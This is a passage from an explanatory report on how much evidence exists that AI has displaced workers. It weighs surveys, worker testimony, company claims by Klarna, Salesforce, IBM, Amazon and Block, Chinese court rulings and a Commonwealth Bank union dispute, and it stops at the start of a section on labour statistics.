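| Dixon | 1,250 people in work | Whether they had lost a job due to AI since 2023 | 3% said yes |

Dixon's 3 per cent is a share of all employed people, so it can't be compared directly with the other two figures. It would be about five million people if it held for the whole American workforce. But it comes from fewer than 50 respondents, and when an event is rare, a few mistaken answers can outnumber the true ones. If 2 per cent of the people who had not lost a job to AI said yes, through carelessness or a wrong guess about the cause, about two-thirds of the yes answers would be wrong. The survey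 also left out everyone who was jobless at the time, which biases the figure downward. Dixon notes that workers may struggle to tell whether AI was to blame.

### Fear of losing a job to AI

Many more workers fear losing a job to AI than say they have lost one. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports Gallup's September 2026 results, in which 27 per cent of US workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year.

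*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 25,146 respondents, conducted in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. Respondents estimated the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average estimate was 20 per cent. People who used generative AI at work averaged 25 per cent, and people who did not averaged 18 per cent.

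The 20 per cent figure is based on answers from far fewer than 25,146 people. The question was not in the first wave, and in the next four it went only to people who used generative AI at work. In the last wave, in March 2026, it went to everyone except people who had never heard of generative AI, for whom the questionnaire ended early. If the waves were about the same size, roughly 4,200 people took part in the last one.

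Few workers also gave answers close to the average. Among those who did not use AI at work, 53 per cent put their risk below 5 per cent, so a minority with much higher answers pulled the average up. Asking about AI alone may also raise the estimates. Hartley and colleagues cite a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in which workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason in the next 12 months at 13 per cent, on average. Over two years that comes to about 24 per cent, and AI alone would account for 20 of those 24 percentage points. Some workers may see AI as by far their biggest risk, but others might have given a lower figure if they had first considered the other ways they could lose their job.

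#### Does using AI cause the fear?

Workers who used AI more were more afraid of it. Within the same broad occupation and demographic group, workers' estimates of their chance of losing their job were 3.2 points higher for every ten extra hours of use a week. Hartley and colleagues also split AI users into a more fearful half and a less fearful half. The more fearful half were more likely to use AI for programming (17 per cent, against 13 per cent of the less fearful half) and less likely to use it for writing (34 per cent, against 48 per cent).

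Workers may learn how much AI threatens their jobs by using it. Somebody who gets help with a draft sees a tool that speeds up their work, while a programmer who watches AI write working code sees it doing the core of their job. If so, AI's writing should frighten people who write for a living. In the survey, marketing agents who used AI put their risk at 38 per cent and lawyers who used it at 11 per cent, although both groups often used it for writing. The marketing agents' answer fits this idea, but the survey included only 14 of them, so it is barely evidence.

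The link between using AI and fearing job loss suggests that media coverage does not fully explain the fear. If it did, two programmers who read the same news should be about equally worried, however many hours each spends with AI. Marginal Revolution's *More optimistic results on AI and job markets* (2026) quotes Hartley as saying that workers perceive the risk "especially when firsthand use reveals that AI can perform key tasks".

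That is a reasonable reading, but the data show only that use and fear are correlated. A worker who is already afraid may use AI more to keep up. An employer planning cuts may push staff to use AI and also give them good reason to worry. Heavy users may also read more news about AI, and the paper doesn't compare people by what they read.

Direct use also explains differences between workers better than it explains the overall level of fear. People who did not use AI for their jobs still put their risk at 18 per cent, compared with 25 per cent among those who did. Some may have tried a chatbot at home, but they had not watched AI do their own work, so their fear must come largely from other sources. News stories are an obvious candidate. The survey therefore undermines the claim that media coverage is the only source of fear, but coverage may still be an important one.

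The survey also does not show whether the fear is justified. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in layoffs in the more exposed occupations, but they say they cannot tell whether workers are misreading their experience or correctly predicting losses that have not happened yet. For people who answered in March 2026, the two years end in March 2028.

In Gallup's survey, workers who used AI more were less likely to have lost their jobs. Of the laid-off group, 62 per cent had used AI once a year or less, compared with 50 per cent of people in work. Among technology workers, Gallup estimated the probability of a layoff at about 18 per cent for those who used AI less than monthly and 6 per cent for the rest. Gallup did not establish cause and effect, although HRD's headline treats the link that way. Harter suggested that regular users may get more done, or that employers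 may be watching how often staff use the tools. Employers may also have closed teams whose work gave them little use for AI. Even if some employers chose whom to dismiss based on AI use, those layoffs would be displacement only if AI then took over the work.

### Testimony

Surveys record a layoff in a few words or a ticked box, while journalists collect longer accounts that can describe how the work changed before the worker lost the job. In *How AI replaced me*, for example, Uchino-Beach (2026) describes losing her job at an education technology company, where she helped school districts use the software they had bought. The company cut 40 people, about a fifth of its workforce. She writes that an hour after she lost her job, the chief executive read staff a script, written by Anthropic's Claude, about "ultimately replacing these roles with AI".

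She could truthfully say on a survey that her employer blamed AI, but her essay also gives reasons to doubt that AI was the whole cause. Sales were down on the previous year, customers were unhappy and the company was missing its deadlines. Months later she was still unsure whether AI could do her job, and she gathered from former colleagues that the company was unsure too. Her account would fit an anticipatory cut, or AI washing, at least as well as displacement.

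She also explains why the work might be hard to automate. One district might stop using the company's lesson slides because its teachers know the material well, and another because its teachers have given up on the curriculum. The usage data would look the same for both, but she could tell them apart because she had talked to the teachers. An investigator could use her explanation to decide what to check, such as who talks to the districts now and whether the districts renewed their contracts.

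The best-known collection of such accounts is *AI Killed My Job*, a series by the technology journalist Brian Merchant in his newsletter, Blood in the Machine. Merchant invited workers affected by AI to write to him. He has interviewed hundreds of them, according to *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026). The series has covered technology workers, translators and artists. An instalment in December 2025 added accounts from 12 copywriters, according to *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry* (Willison, 2025).

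Some claims in these accounts are easier to check than others. A contract or payslip can confirm that a person worked somewhere, and old invoices can show that the work dwindled or stopped. The employer's reasons are much harder to confirm, so an account that is reliable about what happened to someone's work may still include a guess about why. The records that would show those reasons belong to the employer, and a contributor who still works there may not want a journalist to ask for them.

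#### Changes that layoff counts miss

Testimony is most useful for changes that involve no layoff. One copywriter Willison quotes went from feeling valued to being "relegated to someone who edits AI". Translators describe a similar change. According to FT Chinese's *How AI has de-skilled translation*, many agencies stopped paying freelancers to translate subtitles from scratch and introduced "machine translation post-editing", in which a person corrects a machine's draft. The two accounts come from different journalists and different trades, so it is more likely that the change extends beyond one person's bad luck.

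A freelancer in this position may lose income without losing a client. For example, an agency might send her as many subtitles as before but pay half as much for each. She would not be in Gallup's laid-off group, and she might well answer no if Dixon asked whether she had lost a job. This is still displacement, because software now does part of the work the agency used to pay her for.

#### Why testimony cannot give a rate

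Futurism raised the possibility that forecasts of mass job losses were marketing hype, then introduced Merchant's accounts from technology workers as a way to "get to the bottom of it all". A collection like his cannot settle that question, because he asked to hear from people AI had affected, and people it had not affected had no reason to reply. His newsletter is also billed as being for "everyone Silicon Valley is happening to", which probably attracts readers who are already critical of the industry.

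Nobody knows how many affected workers did not write in, so more letters would not make an estimate possible. A rise in letters from one year to the next might only mean that the newsletter had gained subscribers.

Merchant's conclusion is more cautious than the title of his series. In *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, Merchant (2026) writes that instead of replacing tens of millions of workers, AI is "mostly making them miserable". That is also a claim about how common something is, which letters from volunteers can't establish. To find out how many translators have lost work, a researcher would have to ask a random sample of translators the same questions, including those who are as busy as ever.

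## Well-known company examples and what follow-up found

People who want firmer evidence than letters from workers often turn to a few large companies whose executives have given figures for AI's effect on their workforce. The five that come up most are the Swedish payments company Klarna, the software company Salesforce, IBM, Amazon, and Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App. There is good evidence that AI took over work people used to do at Klarna and Salesforce, but none of the five companies has shown how many people lost their jobs because of AI.

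### Klarna

In a press release on 27 February 2024, Klarna announced that a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's technology had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna (2024) added that the assistant was "doing the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents". OpenAI published the same figures on its website.

Klarna's figure of 700 is an estimate of the work the assistant did, and it depends on how the company converted chats into workers. Klarna said that customers now resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from 11. If each of the 2.3 million conversations would have taken 11 minutes of an agent's undivided attention, the assistant would have been doing the work of about 2,600 people. Klarna must have calculated the 700 another way, perhaps because agents handle several chats at once or because the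 11 minutes included time spent waiting.

By coincidence, Klarna had also laid off about 700 employees, a tenth of its workforce, in 2022. It blamed inflation and economic uncertainty at the time, according to The Next Web's *Klarna deepens automation fears* (2024). Klarna's press office told Shibu, a reporter for *Entrepreneur*, that those layoffs were unrelated to the assistant. The dates support this, since the assistant did not go live until early 2024.

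Most of the agents whose work the assistant took over were not Klarna employees. When Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, announced the results, he said that outsourcing companies employed the roughly 3,000 agents who had handled its customer service. He expected these companies to move agents to other clients in the short term. Agents who moved kept their jobs, even though Klarna was buying less of their employers' time. Any agents who were dismissed were displaced, but from firms that news stories about Klarna rarely mention. Only the outsourcing companies' staffing records could show how many agents moved and how many were dismissed.

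Klarna also shrank its own workforce without a layoff. In December 2023 Siemiatkowski said the company had stopped hiring except in engineering, so it would get smaller as people left. The Next Web reports that Klarna attributed the freeze to productivity gains from AI. But Klarna had started 2023 with steep losses, as Fortune (2024) points out, and might have stopped hiring anyway.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had put too much weight on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was recruiting again so that customers could always reach a human. This was a partial reversal, since a company can hire people for difficult or upsetting queries while software still answers most routine ones. Klarna is therefore a real example of AI taking over work, though the number of people who lost their jobs as a result is unknown.

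### Salesforce

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said on a podcast at the end of August 2025 that he had reduced the company's customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads" (Fortune, 2025). Agentforce, an AI system that Salesforce also sells to other companies, had taken over the work. *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that Benioff said the AI and human staff had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with nearly identical customer satisfaction.

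The 4,000 figure is how much one team shrank. A team can shrink when a company dismisses people, moves them to other jobs in the company, or does not replace those who leave. After the podcast, Salesforce told journalists that it had moved hundreds of support staff into areas such as sales and professional services. A spokesperson also said that Agentforce had reduced the number of support cases, so the company no longer needed to "actively backfill support engineer roles", according to TechRepublic's *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs*.

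Salesforce's later statements have added little. In an undated article about its workforce, the company attributes the smaller support team to "attrition and redeployment". On 29 April 2026, Salesforce (2026) again said that it had redeployed hundreds of support engineers and had not refilled other roles. It did not say how many people had left, or how many did so voluntarily.

If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, more than 3,000 posts disappeared in some other way. If the reduction began when Salesforce put Agentforce on its help website in early 2025, more than a third of the support team left the company within about eight months, which is a lot for people leaving by choice. The reduction may have started earlier, Benioff may have been speaking loosely, or Salesforce may have dismissed some of the staff.

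The evidence that AI took over the work is much better. Salesforce says Agentforce resolves 63 per cent of the questions customers put to it, and TechRepublic reports that support costs fell by 17 per cent from the start of 2025. Salesforce has an obvious interest in advertising its own product, and some of the people who asked Agentforce a question would otherwise have searched the help pages without contacting an engineer. Even so, a much smaller team was supporting a growing business. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the University of Oxford, told the Financial Times in August 2026 that he had seen no compelling evidence that companies announcing such cuts were automating a lot of work. Salesforce's support team looks like a counterexample. In the same article, carried in The Irish Times, Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, cites it as a sign that AI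 is already affecting customer service jobs.

The number of people Agentforce displaced may differ from the number of posts that disappeared. Ankita Piludaria, one of the engineers in the company's April article, moved from technical support to contract renewals and remained employed. Someone who resigned for a better job elsewhere was not displaced either. Depending on how the other 3,000 or so posts disappeared, Agentforce may have displaced almost nobody or several thousand people.

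### IBM

In May 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the company would suspend or slow hiring for back-office jobs, such as those in human resources. IBM had about 26,000 back-office employees, and Krishna said that over five years he "could easily see 30% of that getting replaced by AI and automation." Fortune (2023) put this at roughly 7,800 jobs. An IBM spokesperson said part of any reduction would come from not replacing people who left. The 7,800 figure was a forecast for 2028 and covered automation in general as well as AI.

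That April, Krishna had written that IBM needed just 50 people using AI for human resources work that had previously taken 700, according to Fortune (2023). He said this freed employees to spend more time on career guidance and support for managers. Like Klarna's 700, his figures describe an amount of work, and he didn't say that 650 people had lost their jobs.

Two years later, in May 2025, he was more specific, telling the Wall Street Journal that IBM had used AI to replace the work of "a couple hundred" human resources workers. The quoted words are the newspaper's, as reproduced in Slashdot's *IBM CEO Says AI Has Replaced Hundreds of Workers*. Shibu (2025) reports in *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO* that the software, AskHR, handles 94 per cent of routine tasks such as producing pay statements. Shibu calls the job reductions layoffs, but a company can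 replace people's work without dismissing them. SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff, noted that IBM had not said when the reductions took place.

Krishna added that IBM's "total employment has actually gone up", because the savings had paid for more programmers and salespeople. But IBM's annual reports show that its workforce fell by almost 12,000 in the last full year before he spoke, from 282,200 at the end of 2023 to 270,300 at the end of 2024. He may have been comparing other dates, or counting employees differently.

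A rise or fall in IBM's total headcount would be little evidence of AskHR's effect, because two hundred people are less than 0.1 per cent of the workforce and the company gains or loses many times that number in an ordinary year. Krishna's statement supports the claim that AI took over a few hundred people's work in one department, but not that it replaced thousands of people at IBM or caused the company to grow.

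### Amazon

Amazon's executives have explained its job cuts differently at different times. In June 2025 Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told employees that he expected AI to reduce the total corporate workforce "in the next few years", according to Fortune (2025). On 28 October the company said it was cutting 14,000 corporate jobs. Retail Dive reported that Beth Galetti, who runs human resources, told staff the aim was to reduce bureaucracy and remove layers of management. But she also pointed to AI when explaining why a company that was performing well needed to do this, calling the current generation of the technology "the most transformative technology we've seen since the Internet".

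Two days later Jassy told investors that the decision was not driven by finances and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). He said the reason was culture. In December, US Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Amazon to ask about the basis for the cuts. Gallego (2025) complained that the company had told workers to educate themselves about AI without firmly committing to retrain them.

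In January 2026 Amazon cut about 16,000 more corporate roles. Galetti's memo, published by Amazon (2026), again gave the aims as "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy". The two rounds totalled 30,000 job cuts, the largest reduction in Amazon's history, according to GeekWire. That is nearly 9 per cent of the 350,000 corporate staff Amazon reported in early 2023, the last time it published a figure.

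Smaller cuts followed throughout the year:

- In July Amazon cut jobs in the division that builds its own large AI models, saying that it was "sharpening our focus", according to Millward (2026), in *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*.
- In October it cut hundreds of jobs in customer service, support for sellers and retail engineering, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*.
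- In early December it confirmed cuts to fewer than 1,000 corporate jobs in Kindle, books, Amazon Business and human resources, according to Betz (2026), in *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units*. About 300 were in the team that runs its stores, James (2026), in *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again*, reported.

*Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026) covers Amazon's December cuts. Despite the title, the spokesperson's statement quoted in the article is about team structures and does not mention AI. Amazon also told a Seattle news outlet that the cuts were part of a reduction it had already announced.

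Jassy's statements do not strictly contradict each other, because the one in June was a forecast and his denial in October covered only the present. Both would fit anticipatory cuts. Growth is another possible reason for the layoffs. Amazon's workforce nearly doubled between 2019 and June 2025, to 1.5 million, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon CEO Reveals the Real Reason Behind the Company’s 14,000 Job Cuts*. That total includes warehouse workers, so it is weak evidence of whether Amazon hired too many office workers.

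Amazon is therefore a poor example of AI replacing workers on a large scale. The company denied it, and nobody has published records showing that AI took over the work of the 30,000 workers. However, the denial doesn't prove that AI replaced none of them. The October 2026 cuts in customer service deserve the closest look, because Klarna and Salesforce had already automated much of the same kind of work.

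### Block

On 26 February 2026 Jack Dorsey, Block's chief executive, announced about 4,000 job cuts, which would shrink the company from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. Executives had described the previous year as one of the strongest in Block's history, according to Payment Expert's *AI made us do it* (2026). Dorsey gave AI as the main reason for the cuts. He told shareholders that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company", Kurtenbach (2026) reported. Amrita Ahuja, the chief financial officer, wrote of smaller teams "using AI to automate more work", according to The Daily Upside's *With AI Washing, C-Suite Lets Tech Take the Credit (and the Blame)*.

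Less than three weeks earlier, Block had been planning a smaller cut for a different reason. *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported on 7 February a plan that would have cut around 1,000 people. The company had been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged, and had made a series of job cuts that it often tied to annual performance, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026).

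Block had also grown quickly, from 3,835 employees at the end of 2019 to 12,985 at the end of 2023, according to its annual reports. Even after the February cut, it had about 50% more employees than in 2019. If the 4,000 job cuts include those Block was already planning, AI can account for at most about 3,000 of them, and Block may have made some of those because it had hired too many people.

Shares in Dorsey's company rose by more than 20 per cent before the market opened the next day. But the Financial Times found that fewer than half of the job cut announcements in the year to August 2026 raised the company's share price the following day. Shares in companies that cited AI did almost 10 per cent worse than the Nasdaq over the next 30 trading days.

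Block's later results show that it could operate without these people, at least for a few months. In August, Dorsey said that AI was helping the company develop and release products faster (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). In the third quarter, gross profit rose 22 per cent from a year earlier and adjusted operating income rose 92 per cent (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026*). The company then raised its full-year profit forecast (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*).

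商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), an article from Taiwan, takes these results as a sign that AI and automation are making up for the staff cuts. It notes that product development spending fell by 11 per cent while gross profit grew. But 24/7 Wall St. attributes the rise in operating income almost entirely to lending, since Cash App's consumer loans grew by 40 per cent to $19 billion. Dismissing thousands of people also raises profit, whatever happens to their work. The accounts would look much the same if AI had taken over their tasks, if their colleagues were working harder, or if Block had never needed so many people.

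AI probably did take over some of the work. Block has built its own AI tool, Goose. J.P. Gownder, another Forrester analyst, told The Daily Upside that AI washing is less of a problem in software development because AI can now produce good code quickly. But nobody outside the company can say whether AI replaced 300 of the jobs or 3,000. Dorsey also has a new reason to emphasise AI, since Block has begun selling its internal AI tools to other businesses. Block has since cut more jobs, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*.

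### Errors in the retelling

The original statements were often more careful than later accounts of them. One common mistake is to treat an amount of work as a number of dismissals. Salesforce began an article about its own workforce by claiming that Klarna made headlines in 2023 for "replacing 700 customer service employees with AI". Klarna made the announcement in 2024, and the 700 referred to an amount of work, not to employees it had replaced. The Daily Upside made a similar mistake about Salesforce, writing that Benioff said he had laid off 4,000 workers when he had said only that he had 4,000 fewer.

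Other writers report plans as if they had already happened. Xataka On's *IBM Laid Off 8,000 Workers to Replace Them With AI* turns Krishna's five-year forecast into a completed layoff and rounds up the number. People Matters' *IBM fires 8,000 for AI efficiency* adds that IBM "quietly rehires to fill the gaps". People who think AI is destroying jobs can cite the layoffs, and people who think AI doesn't work can cite the rehiring, but neither claim follows from what Krishna said.

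Confusing gross cuts with net change can also mislead in both directions. Salesforce says it is adding thousands of roles in sales and professional services, so its support cuts do not show that the company as a whole is shrinking. But hiring elsewhere does not cancel out displacement. If the invented call centre hired 12 salespeople after its software replaced ten agents, it would have two more employees than before, but ten people would still have lost their jobs to AI. The new jobs would help only those of the ten who were hired for them.

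Finally, people go on citing early reports after the facts have changed. Articles from October 2025 put Amazon's cuts at 14,000, less than half the total three months later. Klarna's best-known figures cover a single month in early 2024, before it started recruiting people again. In August 2026 the Financial Times still described Salesforce's "slashing of 4,000 customer support positions", four months after the company published its account of moving hundreds of those people to other jobs.

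## Cases examined by courts and tribunals

Klarna, Salesforce and the other three companies chose which figures to publish, and nobody could make them produce the rest. An employer in a legal dispute has less control over the evidence. The worker or union on the other side can contest the employer's account, and often knows the work well enough to spot errors. Both sides produce records, such as contracts, dismissal letters and payslips, that outsiders rarely see after an ordinary layoff. A false statement can also lose the case or bring a penalty, a risk a company may not face when it exaggerates in a press release.

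These safeguards work best on facts that the two sides dispute and that affect the result. If a worker would win whether or not software took over the job, a judge has little reason to find out whether it did. For this reason, the best-known cases, which come from China, are limited evidence of whether software caused the job losses.

### The Hangzhou case

In November 2022 a technology company in the eastern Chinese city of Hangzhou hired a man surnamed Zhou as a quality assurance supervisor, at 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. According to eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, his tasks included matching users' queries with large language models and filtering out content that was illegal or violated privacy. AI later took over his work of checking AI output.

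In early 2025 the company proposed moving Zhou to a lower-level post at 15,000 yuan a month, a 40 per cent pay cut. He refused, and the company ended his contract, citing restructuring and reduced staffing needs. It offered him 311,695 yuan in compensation, but he wanted more and went to arbitration. Chinese law requires this step before a labour dispute can go to court, as Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) explains. The panel ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him more than 260,000 yuan.

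The company sued in August 2025 and lost in the Yuhang District Court. It appealed to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which upheld the decision and published the case on 28 April 2026. Most reports give the award without explaining how it relates to the company's earlier offer. If the award was all Zhou received, he got less than the offer he had turned down. Information Age's *Tech worker replaced by AI wins court battle* describes the award as further compensation, which makes more sense.

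China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer end a contract when a "major change in the objective circumstances" has made it impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. Such a change is typically a relocation or a merger, and the courts held that replacing Zhou with AI did not qualify. They also found that the company had not shown the contract was impossible to perform, and that a post with a 40 per cent pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.

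Swezey (2026), in *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds*, reports that the court also said more broadly that companies cannot unilaterally lay off staff or cut their pay because of technological progress. But Chinese employers still have lawful ways to replace people with AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that an employer and employee can agree to end a contract, and that another article of the same law allows redundancies arising from major technological innovation.

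### The Beijing case

Four months earlier, on 26 December 2025, Beijing's human resources bureau had published a similar case. A technology company had employed a man surnamed Liu since July 2009 to collect map data manually. In early 2024 it switched entirely to AI-led automated collection and abolished his department. It dismissed him late that year, relying, like Zhou's employer, on the rule about a major change in circumstances.

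The arbitration panel held that the rule covers only changes an employer can neither foresee nor prevent. Huanqiu's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确:构成违法解除* (2025) gives the panel's examples, including natural disasters and relocations that follow a change in law or policy. Liu's employer had chosen to adopt AI to compete, and the panel reasoned that dismissing him for it passed an ordinary business risk on to a worker. Taylor Wessing adds that the company also lacked sufficient evidence that it had tried to agree new terms with him, and that two courts upheld the award.

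### Proved, conceded or assumed

In both cases, the employer said that AI had taken over the work. The panels and courts could accept this without proof, and the workers did not need to dispute it, because the dismissals were unlawful even if it was true. If it was false, the employers had even less of a defence. The published accounts do not describe any test of the software, any count of the answers it checked or the roads it mapped, or any evidence about who did the work afterwards.

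A concession of this kind is still better evidence than a line in a press release. Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* reports that the judge, Shi Guoqiang, attributed Zhou's dismissal to AI's cost advantage rather than to business cuts, poor management or an effort to reduce losses. Those other reasons might have given the company a better defence, so it had good reason to produce any evidence it had for them.

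However, the company may have expected the AI argument to win, which would have given it a motive to exaggerate. Reports conflict on when it first mentioned AI. Sixth Tone writes that Zhou learned of this reason only during the arbitration, but according to 德闻 (2026), in *AI代替人类员工?*, the company gave it when it tried to move him to the lower post. A reason written down before the dismissal would be more convincing than one the company's lawyers first raised afterwards.

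Zhou's job existed because the company ran language models, so the right comparison is with the same company running the same models and still paying people to check them, not with a world without AI. Taylor Wessing writes that Liu's employer was responding to market shifts as well as to new technology, so it might have shrunk the manual unit anyway. Displacement is still the most likely explanation for both job losses. The evidence is stronger for Liu, because the company replaced the whole activity his department existed to do.

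The Hangzhou court decided whether the company could lawfully dismiss the employee, but some accounts treat its ruling as a finding about cause. OECD's *Chinese Court Rules AI-Driven Dismissal Unlawful* (2026), an AI incident database entry with a summary labelled as AI-generated, states that the system's use "directly caused harm to the employee's employment status", which may well be true.

### Documented without a name

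Pak (2026) notes in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* that the court identified Zhou only by his surname and did not name his employer. 德闻 marks even the surname as a pseudonym. Yet the case is much better documented than most stories that give a full name. An arbitration panel and two courts dealt with the parties directly, and the published account gives his role, his pay, the post he refused and the order of events. Uchino-Beach, by contrast, wrote under her own name about losing her job at an education technology company, so readers know whom to ask, but they have no records with which to check why the company cut her job.

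Without the names, a reporter cannot ask Zhou's employer whether the software still does the checking or whether the company later hired somebody to do it. The published accounts don't identify the software either. People outside the case have to trust the court's summary on these points.

Anonymous cases are also hard to count. In June 2026 a court in Guangzhou published the case of a graphic designer surnamed Wei, whose employer had paid him 41,000 yuan in severance after AI took over his work. The court ordered the employer to pay another 35,000, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026). A month earlier, Sixth Tone had mentioned a 2024 ruling, also from Guangzhou, in favor of a graphic designer at a technology company that had turned to AI programs including the image generator Midjourney. The two reports may describe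 the same designer, so someone compiling a list of AI job losses from news reports could easily count him twice.

### Forty-five roles at Commonwealth Bank

In the best-known Australian dispute, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, began using an AI "voice bot" on its customer enquiries line in June 2025. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* reported that the system asked callers what they needed and passed them to a specialist where appropriate. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reported that in July the bank told the Finance Sector Union it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them because of the bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

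The union's members who worked on those phone lines said calls were instead rising, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. In *We're disputing CBA's anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work*, the Finance Sector Union accuses the bank of failing to back up the 2,000 figure and refusing to explain how it had chosen the roles, and asks members to send in evidence about their workloads. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

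In August the bank reversed the job cuts. A spokesperson told Information Age that the bank's initial assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that "this error meant the roles were not redundant". The bank apologised and let the 45 employees choose between staying, moving to another job at the bank and leaving with a payment. The next hearing was due on 25 August, according to Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, so the bank conceded before the Commission had ruled on the cuts.

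A ruling in the bank's case might have revealed more about AI than the Chinese rulings did. Joellen Riley, a former dean of the University of Sydney's law school, told Information Age that Australian employers are generally free to dismiss people when new technology reduces the need for their positions, provided they consult unions and pay redundancy entitlements. Australian employers must be able to show that they no longer need the job, whereas Zhou's employer could have shown this and still lost. The Commission might therefore have had to examine call records and staffing. Because the bank backed down, its call and staffing data have not been made public, although its admission has.

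#### What the admission settles

The admission shows that the bank still needed the 45 roles, but not that the bot was useless. Lee writes in *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* that the bank still insisted the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, while conceding that calls had risen. Both could be true. For example, if customers made 3,000 more calls a week than before and the bot handled 2,000, staff would have had 1,000 extra calls to answer instead of 3,000. The bot would then have reduced the bank's need for overtime or new hires without making any existing employee unnecessary.

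Even if the bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week is accurate, it looks too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. It works out to about 44 calls a week per job, or nine a day. If a call takes ten minutes of an employee's time, 2,000 calls are about 333 hours of work, enough for roughly nine people on a 38-hour week. The bot may also have shortened the calls it passed on, and some of the roles may have been part-time, but these effects would have had to be large to account for the other 36 jobs.

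Julia Angrisano, the union's national secretary, accused the bank of using AI "as a cover for slashing secure jobs", which would be AI washing. The evidence fits a careless forecast at least as well, because the union says managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months. An investigator would need the bank's internal papers from before July to tell the two explanations apart.

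A second dispute at the same bank concerned 283 jobs it cut in June 2025. The bank denied that it was directly replacing any of them overseas. Finance Sector Union's *CBA held to account* reports that the Commission told the bank to carry out a review, which found that two of the roles were going offshore. The bank then took down 30 advertisements for jobs in India with the same titles as roles it was cutting in Australia. According to Robbie (2025), *‘These jobs would have disappeared without scrutiny’*, the bank told news.com.au that the two roles belonged to teams whose work was mostly done in India already. The review contradicted the bank's denial but gave little support to the union's claim that the bank was making hundreds of jobs redundant and advertising them overseas. The bank carried out the review itself, so the true number may be higher than two.

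### Which disputes become public

Most people who lose a job never bring a case. An Australian has 21 days to file an unfair dismissal claim, and someone who has found other work or needs a reference may prefer not to. The 45 bank employees had a union to collect evidence and argue for them, but only 13.1 per cent of Australian workers belonged to one in August 2024, American Banker notes. An employer facing a claim can offer money to settle it, often on private terms. The bank's retreat became widely known partly because the union wanted to publicise a win.

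The disputes that become public cover a tiny share of job cuts. From September 2025 to November 2026, Australia's four biggest banks cut or planned to cut about 6,000 jobs, according to The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). The union blames AI and offshoring for many of the sector's job losses.

In China, officials also choose which cases the public hears about. Sixth Tone reports that Hangzhou's courts handled 12,359 labour disputes in 2025, up 62 per cent in a year, and that a court white paper mentions a growing number involving AI and big data. Zhou's case was one of a small set that the court published as "typical examples" just before International Workers' Day. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes these cases as exemplary and relays advice that firms should retrain staff and workers should keep their skills up to date. Beijing's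 bureau published Liu's case in a list of ten.

A court choosing a teaching example will probably prefer a case with clear facts, such as an employer openly saying that AI replaced the worker, to one with several causes, although cases with several causes may be more common. Zhou, Liu and Wei all won, but their cases cannot be used to estimate how often workers win, because officials may not have published the defeats. Nor do these wins establish that workers are widely protected. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told Michigan Public that the state lacks the capacity or the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously.

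The rulings will probably change the evidence in later cases too. Taylor Wessing advises employers not to rely only on a major change in circumstances when AI replaces a position, and to consider retraining, redeployment or a negotiated exit. An employer that follows this advice may keep the worker or pay them to leave, in which case no court will record that AI was involved. If Chinese courts publish fewer such cases in 2027, companies could be replacing fewer people, or they could have stopped giving AI as the reason.

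## What labour statistics can and cannot detect

Labour statistics cover job losses that never reach a court or a newspaper, because an employer that pays a worker to leave quietly still reports one fewer employee in the next government survey. But the statistics don't record whether AI was the reason, so economists have to infer its effect from patterns in the totals, where a small effect is easy to miss.

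### How big the effect would have to be

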